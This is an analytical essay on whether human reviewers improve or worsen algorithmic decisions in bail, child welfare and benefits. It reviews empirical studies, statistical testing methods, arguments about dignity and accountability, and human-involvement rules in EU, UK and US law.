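To get around the hidden outcomes, they used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Since the two judges see similar people, an evaluator can take the lenient judge's 90, let the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The records contain every outcome this comparison needs. (The algorithm gets some help, because the lenient judge has already removed ten people.)

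The New York result is about judges who decide without the algorithm. It suggests that software could do better than these judges, but it can't show whether judges who saw the software's recommendations would improve on those recommendations. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, but his estimate has the same limitation.

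Angelova and colleagues' 2023 study comes closest to the comparison needed here, because its judges saw the algorithm's recommendations and overrode 18% of them. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share, so that a judge wouldn't look worse than the algorithm merely for being more lenient.

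To estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm, the researchers compared judges. Among defendants whom the algorithm rated below a certain risk, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate for each judge's defendants against the share that judge released, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the rate if everyone in the group were released. They repeated this for a range of risk levels.

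On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Under a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

A more dramatic finding, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, needs more caution. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. The rate among the 83% whom judges did release was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the rate among detained defendants would be only about 9%, which would mean that judges were detaining the safer people. But the margin of error is wide enough that the true rate for detained defendants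 could be about 20%.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The successful 10% were therefore not just lucky. They also did not succeed by deferring to the algorithm, since they overrode it about as often as the other judges did. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way.

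The successful and less successful judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, such as that a defendant posed a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the successful judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

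A court might therefore want to let only the successful judges override the algorithm, but it would have trouble identifying them. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and 110 overrides, and the researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably. Experience, politics and a background as a prosecutor did not predict success. Former police officers were less likely to be in the successful group, but that is a poor basis for deciding which judges to trust.

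### A trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal history. The researchers calculated it for 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study but showed it to the judge in only a random half of the cases. The judge then either imposed cash bail or released the person on a promise to return to court.

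Randomization solves part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 defendants would commit no new crime if released without bail. Nobody knows this number, but it should be about the same in both randomized groups. If the judge releases 600 of these people without bail in the group without the score and 620 in the group with it, the score has spared 20 people needless bail. An evaluator can calculate this difference without knowing the 750, because the outcomes of released defendants are visible.

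In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to needless bail or to releases that ended in a new arrest. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, so the judge still went against it in roughly a quarter of cases.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for how the score would compare with the judge. Even at the end of the range most favorable to the score, it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, would also have imposed more. When both kinds of error are counted, the judge was reliably better than the score only if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a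 new arrest. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and no ratio the researchers tried favored the score.

### Screeners with faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a malfunctioning algorithm at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which calls to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, and needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a family with a very high risk of having a child removed. A technical fault fed the algorithm wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a record, so some families got the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 calls.

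The screeners often acted as if they had seen the right score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the underrated families they investigated then received services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families the algorithm flagged as very high risk, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

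This is good evidence that people can catch a broken algorithm, but much weaker evidence about how they do with a working one. The researchers mainly judged screeners against the corrected score, so a screener who rightly disagreed with it would count as wrong. They could check receipt of services only for families that a screener had sent someone to investigate, which is the selective-labels problem again.

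### Why the studies disagree

The two bail studies conflict partly because they treat harshness differently. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail more readily than the judge imposed it. Only about a quarter of the defendants were arrested for a new crime, so a harsh rule will usually do worse if both kinds of error count equally. Even for someone with a 40% chance of a new arrest, bail is more likely to be needless than not. A county could fix this by raising the score at which the algorithm recommends bail. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so their result depends on how well each ranks defendants, while the Dane County result also depends on the choice of cut-off.

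The people in these studies also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes and judges typically asked the defendant nothing, so they had few chances to spot anything like Meehl's broken leg. The Allegheny screeners had listened to the call and could open the records that the algorithm was misreading. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so screeners trained since then might not do as well.

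The quality of the algorithm matters too. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. *Man and Machine*, a wide-ranging review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites evidence that common pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one defendant who will get into trouble and one who won't, they rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time. That leaves judges plenty of room to improve on the tools or to do worse. The review concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help.

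### Racial bias

Lobel, who proposes a right to automation, argues that algorithms in the courts reduce racial bias. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation supports this claim, because the simulated algorithm reduced either crime or jailing while also reducing racial disparities. In Dane County, however, the score alone would have made more total errors than the judge for non-white defendants. The comparison was inconclusive for white defendants.

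Both results are about algorithms that decide alone, but an algorithm that only advises a judge can increase disparities. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how bail decisions changed when judges began to see recommendations alongside the same risk predictions as before. Albright found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

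Lobel could fairly reply that people caused this gap, and that an algorithm acting alone would have treated identical scores the same way, though that is fair only if the scores mean the same thing for both groups. But removing every judge would also remove some who are fairer than the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer too. In Allegheny County, introducing the score did not significantly change racial gaps. Lobel's claim therefore holds for some algorithms in some courts, and each court would have to check its own algorithm.

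### What an agency could do

An agency that wants to test its own reviewers could start by running the algorithm silently, recording its output for every case without showing it to anyone. This changes no decisions and costs little. It records what staff decide unaided and shows how often, and in which kinds of case, they disagree with the algorithm. But it can't show how staff will respond to the advice once they see it, and the outcomes of harsh decisions remain hidden.

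Next, the agency could show staff the algorithm's advice in a random half of cases, as in Dane County. It could do this even where the law requires a person to decide. This would measure whether the advice helps the staff, but not whether the staff improve on the algorithm. To measure that directly, the agency would have to let the algorithm's answer stand in a random sample of the cases where staff disagree with it. A lender could reasonably do this with small loans. A court would find it much harder to justify, although releasing a few low-risk defendants whom a judge would have detained is easier to defend than detaining people at random.

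Independent review is another way to get missing answers. Treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest can prevent anyone from learning whether the patient would have recovered, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. The method should work even better for benefit claims, because a panel can check the facts and rules that determine the right answer. It is weaker for bail, where the panel can only offer another prediction. The reviewers should not know which answer came from the software.

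If none of this is possible, the agency can calculate how much the hidden outcomes could change the result. Suppose judges make 100 overrides. Sixty are lenient, and 33 of those turn out to be right. The other 40 are harsh, and their outcomes are unknown. The total number of correct overrides could then be anywhere from 33 to 73, which is too wide a range to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues tried the same approach on their data, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

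A limited assumption can narrow the range a great deal. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and visible cases that look the same on paper. If p is the rate in the visible cases and Γ is the largest factor by which the odds can differ, the hidden rate lies between

**p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)**

Suppose that 20% of similar defendants who were released got into trouble, and that Γ is 2. The rate among the detained is then between 11% and 33%, so between 4 and 13 of the 40 harsh overrides were right. In total, between 37 and 46 of the 100 overrides were right, so the judges fail the test. They could reach 50 only if Γ were about 3. The agency can publish that figure and let people debate whether judges know enough about defendants to triple the odds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective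 Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem in comparing algorithms with human decisions. The data give only a range unless we assume that judges see nothing that the records omit.

These methods work best together. Mansouri shows how to choose the hidden outcomes that would reduce uncertainty most for the cost of investigating them. In tests on loans whose repayment was known but temporarily concealed, uncovering a well-chosen 16% of the hidden outcomes typically removed 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% when the same number were uncovered at random.

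### How many cases it takes

Suppose an agency can score every disagreement and wants to know whether its staff's overrides are right more often than a coin toss. If the true share of right overrides is p, the number of scored disagreements it needs is

**n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²**

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false result to 5% if the overrides really are no better than a coin toss, and using 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For p = 0.55, the agency needs about 780 disagreements. The number of cases it has to process to get them depends on how often people and the algorithm disagree.

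| True share of right overrides | Scored disagreements needed | Cases, if they disagree in 1 of 20 | Cases, if they disagree in 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 3,800 | 630 |
| 55% | 780 | 15,600 | 2,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 98,000 | 16,300 |

The same numbers apply to staff who are right 45% of the time instead of 55%. A large benefits agency could collect 15,600 cases quickly, but a small hospital might need years and would probably have replaced the software by then. Hospitals that use the same product in the same way could pool their cases.

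These numbers are minimums. If half of the disagreements have hidden outcomes, the agency needs twice as many cases to score the same number, and the half it can score may be unrepresentative. It also needs more cases if a few people make all the decisions, because one person's overrides tend to have similar results. Suppose 20 officials make 39 overrides each, and the correlation between the results of any two overrides by the same official is 0.02. The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + 38 × 0.02, or 1.76, which raises 780 to about 1,370. An inconclusive result is therefore quite likely, and what happens next depends on who bears the burden of proof.

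### Rare disasters

The strongest reason for keeping a person involved may be to prevent a very rare disaster, such as the death of a child whose case the software would have closed. A test of 15,600 cases would probably miss it. If a person prevents one such disaster in every 50,000 cases, the chance that the test includes none is about 73%.

Rare disasters can reverse the result. Suppose the staff make 780 overrides, of which 351 are right and 429 are harmful. They add 78 errors overall, so they fail the test. Suppose the agency also finds no case in which they prevented a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, finding none in 15,600 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 15,600. If the staff do prevent disasters at that rate, they are worth keeping as long as each disaster is more than 26 times as bad as an ordinary error (78 divided by 3). A child's death is far worse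 than 26 unnecessary home visits. Similarly, staff who pass the test may do more harm than good if they occasionally cause a disaster by dismissing a correct warning.

More data may not help if outcomes are hidden. Mansouri gives an example in which a quarter of the outcomes are visible, half of them "yes" and half "no". One algorithm always predicts "yes" and another always predicts "no", so each is wrong about half of the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first algorithm is wrong about 87.5% of people and the second about 12.5%. If every hidden outcome is "yes", the figures swap. No number of additional cases collected in the same way would show which algorithm is wrong more often overall.

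Agencies can learn something about rare failures by creating them on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to experiment by showing screeners wrong scores about real families. But an agency could plant serious errors in copies of closed cases and count how many its staff catch. Staff would have to review the copies along with their normal work, without knowing which cases were copies, because people who expect a test look harder. The agency would still learn only about the kinds of failure it thought to plant.

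## Is there a case for keeping a person who lowers accuracy?

Override counts and planted errors both test whether a person makes decisions more accurate. Institutions also involve people in automated decisions for other reasons, such as explaining a refusal, slowing a process down or protecting jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can play. The table gives an example of each role and a suggested way to tell whether the person is performing it.

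| Role | Example | What would show that the person performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | A doctor rejects a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness | Override counts, in total and for each group of people affected |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive | Results in simulated failures that the person does not expect |
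| Justificatory | An official explains to a prisoner why the answer on parole was no | Whether the reasons match what drove the decision, and whether the prisoner can use them to contest it |
| Dignitary | A judge, rather than a program, sentences a defendant | How people say they were treated, compared with people who got an automated decision |
| Accountability | A doctor answers for a treatment chosen with software's advice | Whether the doctor had the power, information and time to choose differently |
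| Stand-in | An agency appoints a reviewer to show that it has responded to public worry | Nothing beyond the reviewer's presence |
| Friction | A trader must approve each trade, which slows high-frequency trading | The speed and number of trades with and without the approval step |
| Warm body | A driver stays in a self-driving truck to keep the job | The number of jobs kept, and their pay |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into software and explains the result | Mistakes in the entries, and whether clients understand the result |

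An override count tests only the corrective role. It also can't distinguish a reviewer who always agrees with the software from one who has no power to disagree, since neither ever overrides it.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they want a person to play, because each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs to understand how the software reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. A reviewer who makes the software's decisions worse does so mainly by overriding it when it is right, so an institution that wants the reviewer for explanations could keep the reviewer and remove the override. This would resolve many apparent conflicts with accuracy, leaving only those where the benefit depends on a person making the final decision.

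People may also misstate why a human is involved. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to say that they catch errors. Supporters of a 2023 California bill to require human safety operators in self-driving trucks defended it as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. The governor vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel would treat safety and jobs as separate questions, and deal with lost jobs through retraining, taxation and social welfare. That seems right, because the driver benefits from the job while other people on the road bear the risk if the driver makes the truck less safe.

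### Does dignity require a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the main arguments for such a right and concludes that none of them justifies it in general.

One argument is that a machine decision offends human dignity. Huq objects that the word is too vague to settle anything. A 2011 survey of US Supreme Court opinions found the justices using it in five senses. Huq also doubts that people always provide more dignity than machines. Someone who applies for welfare may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them. A machine can be less humiliating. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

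Dignity may still be a reason to keep a person in some settings, though this shows that it is not always one. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision about whether to shoot it down, while a defendant awaiting sentence may have a strong one, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately than the judge. Huq also admits to having no complete answer to the view that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part in decisions about them.

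Some of the benefits are measurable. Huq cites research associated with Tom Tyler, which found that people who felt an official had heard them fairly were more likely to obey the law afterwards, though other researchers have recently challenged this evidence. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but the source of the data affected their views far more than who made the decision. An agency that wanted people to accept its decisions might do better to stop buying data about them from third parties than to add a human reviewer.

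### Giving and hearing reasons

People may also want a human to decide because they want to be given reasons. Huq replies that governments often act without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq also argues that the designers of an algorithm build their reasons into it when they choose its goal and data. But knowing why a designer included income in a formula wouldn't help a refused applicant discover that the agency had recorded the wrong income. Huq notes that other software can help explain individual predictions, which would meet some of the need for reasons without a person.

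The opportunity to give reasons to the decision-maker is harder to replace. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. People discovered the mistake only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this is troubling but argues that a review policy should be judged by all its results, including the correct decisions that reviewers reverse.

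Huq's main example is criminal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, advisory rather than binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion made sentencing less consistent, but weaker evidence that it caused errors, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare with. Huq has more direct evidence from probation, where two studies found that officers' overrides of risk scores made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

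Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Huq uses "calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do, to mean that the tool does not rely on flawed data and meets common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. This is the right aim, but Huq leaves the details for later work. Industry standards could also be low, so a tool could meet them and still do worse than the official it replaced.

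Huq thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little historical data, where nobody can measure the thing to be predicted, or where the decision has a moral component. Solove and Matsumi (2024) go further and argue that decisions about people generally involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, although they agree that people often review algorithms' output badly.

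When a decision is partly moral, a person who seems to lower accuracy may not be making errors. For example, a judge may release a single parent despite the risk of a missed hearing. But moral judgment doesn't excuse a judge who still does badly when the scoring counts everything the law allows judges to consider.

### People who only seem to decide

A person's presence can also hide the fact that no person is making the decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between whether a person is in the loop and whether one appears to be. It describes a clerk at a motor vehicle office who refuses to register a car because the driver's proof of insurance is on a phone instead of on paper. The driver naturally thinks a good enough argument might persuade the clerk, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions.

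Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features kept only as decoration, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. The clerk has no effect on the decisions, so does not make them less accurate. But the driver wastes time arguing with someone who can't help, and voters who believe that people make these decisions have no reason to ask whether they want them automated.

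People sometimes do work that seems automated. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that made phone calls for its users. Google later said that people had started about a quarter of the calls and had stepped in on about 15% of those that began automatically. Hidden work like this would undermine any test of whether people improve on software alone, because the software's score would include it.

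Sometimes an apparent human role is enough. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest that a patient may benefit from a care robot that seems human, and that people may want a person to deliver grave medical news even if a machine made the prognosis. They mention a family who were upset when a "robot" told a patient that he was dying. A human doctor was speaking by video on the robot's screen, and the family wanted a doctor in the room.

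Empathy can often be separated from the decision in the same way. A benefits agency could let software decide claims, and staff could use the time saved to listen to claimants, explain the results and help them find missing documents. Claimants would get more human contact than they do from an official who spends the day processing files, and sympathy or dislike wouldn't influence who gets paid. The staff would have to be honest about what they can't change, or they would be in the same position as the clerk.

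Some people want empathy to affect the decision itself. Huq discusses an argument by Virginia Eubanks, who has studied automated welfare systems, that bias against women and minorities is more likely where empathy is missing. Huq agrees that hostility can be a failure of empathy, but replies that giving officials more discretion also gives the biased ones more room to act on their bias. A society can show compassion through general rules, as Britain did by creating the National Health Service. That is a good argument against relying on individual officials' kindness, but a claimant whose hardship the rules didn't anticipate still needs someone with the power to make an exception.

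### Taking the blame

When a decision goes badly wrong, people want somebody to answer for it. Crootof and colleagues accept this as a reason to have a person in the loop, provided the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who uses software as one source of advice can meet these conditions.

A person who doesn't meet them may become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

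After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials said too little about it. Boeing had considered but rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots to the system's existence. The pilots were in the loop without the information they needed to take responsibility for what the system did.

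Accountability is a weak reason to keep someone who lowers accuracy. If the threat of blame makes reviewers more careful, the benefit should already show up in their override count. If it doesn't, the reviewers add errors and draw blame away from people who might have been better able to prevent those errors. According to Crootof and colleagues, US judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots. The law could instead hold the company or agency liable for its software's mistakes. Victims could then sue a defendant that usually has more money than an employee, and the software's correct decisions would stand.

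### What do people choose?

If a human decision has value apart from accuracy, the people affected should be willing to give something up for it. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes an online survey from the early 2020s in which the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch tested this on about 4,000 people. Each person imagined trying to win a coffee-shop gift card, applying for a bank loan, seeking a place in a clinical trial, or facing a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned a person or an algorithm to decide, gave details such as cost, speed and error rate, and asked whether the respondent wanted to switch.

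| Situation | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| All responses | 52.2% |
| Algorithm and person offer equal value for money | 43% |
| Algorithm costs less or pays more | 61% |
| Algorithm and person are equally fast | 48% |
| Algorithm is faster | 57% |
| Gift card | 56.4% |
| Bank loan | 58.4% |
| Traffic fine | 44% |

When the person and the algorithm differed in accuracy, 74% of respondents chose the more accurate one. When the two were equally accurate, respondents split about evenly. When they had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the person. Most people in these situations therefore seem to have wanted a human mainly because they expected fewer mistakes, although about a quarter chose the less accurate option when accuracy differed.

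Bambauer and Risch conclude that people prefer a human as the stakes rise. The table only partly supports this. A loan usually matters more than a gift card, but respondents were about equally willing to let an algorithm decide either. The traffic fine was the only one of the three decisions in which the state was punishing someone, and that may have mattered as much as the money. The decisions were also hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by choosing badly. The survey provides little evidence of what people would want if they were facing prison or the loss of a child.

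Lobel would give little weight to a preference for people. She attributes it partly to biases such as attachment to the status quo, distrust of anything artificial and overconfidence in human judgment, and cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. She argues that laws requiring human deciders make this worse and risk "perpetuating irrational fears about AI", because they suggest to the public that machines are dangerous.

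The survey offers some support for Lobel's view. Most respondents kept the decider they were assigned, whether it was an algorithm (62%) or a person (58%). A law that makes human decisions the default could therefore increase the demand for them. But keeping a default in a short survey isn't the same as developing a lasting fear, and Lobel says only that current laws have "likely contributed" to the problem. A preference for a human decider can also be rational. A patient may know that a doctor makes more mistakes and still want one for the company. The patients who most need protecting from their own choice are those who wrongly believe that the doctor is more accurate, and telling them the error rates is a milder remedy than banning the doctor.

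### How many extra errors is a human decision worth?

Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. If officials made the final decisions, 600 would be wrong, but every claimant would have the satisfaction of having a person decide. If each error does $2,000 of harm, the 100 extra errors do $200,000 of harm. Even before counting the officials' salaries, human decisions are worth it only if claimants value them at more than $20 each on average.

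Having a person decide might be worth $20 to many of the 10,000 claimants, but the extra errors would cost 100 claimants $2,000 each, perhaps including some who never cared who decided. The agency would also need to check whether those errors fell mostly on one group.

Letting each claimant choose would avoid some of this unfairness, because only those who accepted the extra risk of error would bear it. If a quarter chose an official, the same share as the survey respondents who chose the less accurate decider, and their claims were typical, there would be about 25 extra errors instead of 100.

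Choice works less well when the errors harm someone else. A defendant choosing between a judge and an algorithm would sensibly pick whichever was more likely to order release, but that release could lead to crimes against other people. Bambauer and Risch recognize this limit, and the choices in their survey affected only the person choosing.

### Can an appeal do the same job?

Alternatively, the agency could let the software decide every claim and allow anyone whose claim is denied to appeal to an official. This would offer a human hearing to the claimants most likely to want one, and would take much less staff time than reviewing every claim.

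Huq doubts that even a narrow right of appeal would reduce errors, because the people who appeal may not be those with good cases. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who contest their children's low grades. The grades are correct, but the parents persuade fallible reviewers to raise them, so errors increase.

In the benefits example, the official's effect on accuracy depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose the software refuses 3,000 of the 10,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and wrongly grants another 200. Of the refused claimants, 600 appeal. The official reverses 70% of the wrong refusals among these appeals, but also 10% of the correct ones.

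| Wrongly refused claimants among the 600 appeals | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors, of 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (they appeal more often than others) | 84 | 48 | 464 |
| 60 (they appeal as often as others) | 42 | 54 | 512 |
| 30 (they appeal less often than others) | 21 | 57 | 536 |

The official is equally skilled in every row. Appeals reduce errors only if more than one in eight of the people who appeal were wrongly refused. But even in the last row, the total is lower than the 600 errors officials would make if they decided all 10,000 claims, and they review only 600 claims. The agency might also accept the extra errors in that row if it thought refusing someone who qualifies was more than 2.7 times (57 divided by 21) as bad as paying someone who doesn't.

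The agency can influence who appeals. Huq suspects that whether people appeal depends more on wealth and education than on having a good case, so the agency could write to people in plain language, help them appeal and refer borderline refusals to an official automatically. Crootof and colleagues describe a failure of this kind at Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Of those a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, so human review was a large improvement but nowhere near sufficient.

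Huq also argues that appeals are often pointless because the law fixes which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, an official can't consider anything else. But this argument doesn't apply to someone like Catherine Taylor, whose records were wrong. The agency could limit appeals to claims that a record is mistaken or that a relevant fact is missing, which would also make it harder for people to win by being persistent or likeable.

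Huq's better objection is that appeals fix one case at a time, when the agency should fix the software. In the first row of the table, 180 of the 300 wrongly refused claimants never appeal. If the same faulty database caused many of the refusals that were overturned on appeal, correcting it could help those 180 people too. An agency should therefore record why each appeal succeeded and look for similar cases among the refusals nobody challenged.

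An appeal can come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. A defendant wrongly held before trial may lose a job within days, and a hearing can't undo a crash. An agency can often keep paying an existing benefit until the appeal is over, but a driver who is needed to prevent a collision has to be able to act before it happens.

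## What do present laws test for?

A law that requires a person to take part in automated decisions needs a way to distinguish a real reviewer from someone who approves whatever the software produces. Lawmakers and regulators in Europe and the United States have written several tests for this. The tests cover the reviewer's authority, training and evidence, but none of those described below measures whether the reviewer makes the decisions more accurate. The closest is a California test that depends on how well the software works.

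| Law | When it applies | What shows that a person was really involved |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision; attention to all the relevant data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Ability to understand, disregard, override and stop the system; awareness of automation bias |
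| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Since 5 February 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement, which the Articles barely define |
| Colorado SB 26-189 and its rules | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Authority, expertise, enough time, and study of substantial information besides the output |
| California privacy rules | From 1 January 2027 | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, authority to change the decision |
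| California SB 947 | From 1 July 2027 | Supporting information that corroborates the output |

### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan does. An organization may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. None of these exceptions depends on how accurate the software is.

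Because the ban covers only solely automated decisions, an organization can try to escape it by adding an employee who approves everything. The researcher Ben Wagner named this practice "quasi-automation", as SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts. To prevent this, European regulators finalized guidelines in 2018 that require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Much of what lawyers now call meaningful human involvement comes from these guidelines.

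In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a lender that had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore doesn't put it outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the score settles the outcome in practice.

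This test is a sensible way to stop companies from avoiding the rules by having an employee sign off on automated decisions, but it reveals little about whether a person should be involved. If a bank's staff agree with the score 97% of the time, they may be approving it without thinking, or the score may rarely be wrong. Only the loans' outcomes could distinguish between these explanations, and Article 22 doesn't require anyone to check them.

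Uber's recent fine shows the same priorities. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and permanently closed some accounts with low ratings. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions and failed to tell drivers about them. Neither breach depends on whether the software blocked the right drivers. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions.

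The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) reads the proposal as turning a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament still had to settle its own. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

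### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

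Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This bias is real, but only harmful overrides can make decisions worse than the software's own, and Article 14 doesn't warn about those. Awareness of the bias also may not help much, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's answers contained planted errors.

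The Act's accuracy test, in Article 15, applies to the system. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act also sets requirements for the overseer, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how the system and the overseer perform together. Regulators could read "effectively" as requiring this.

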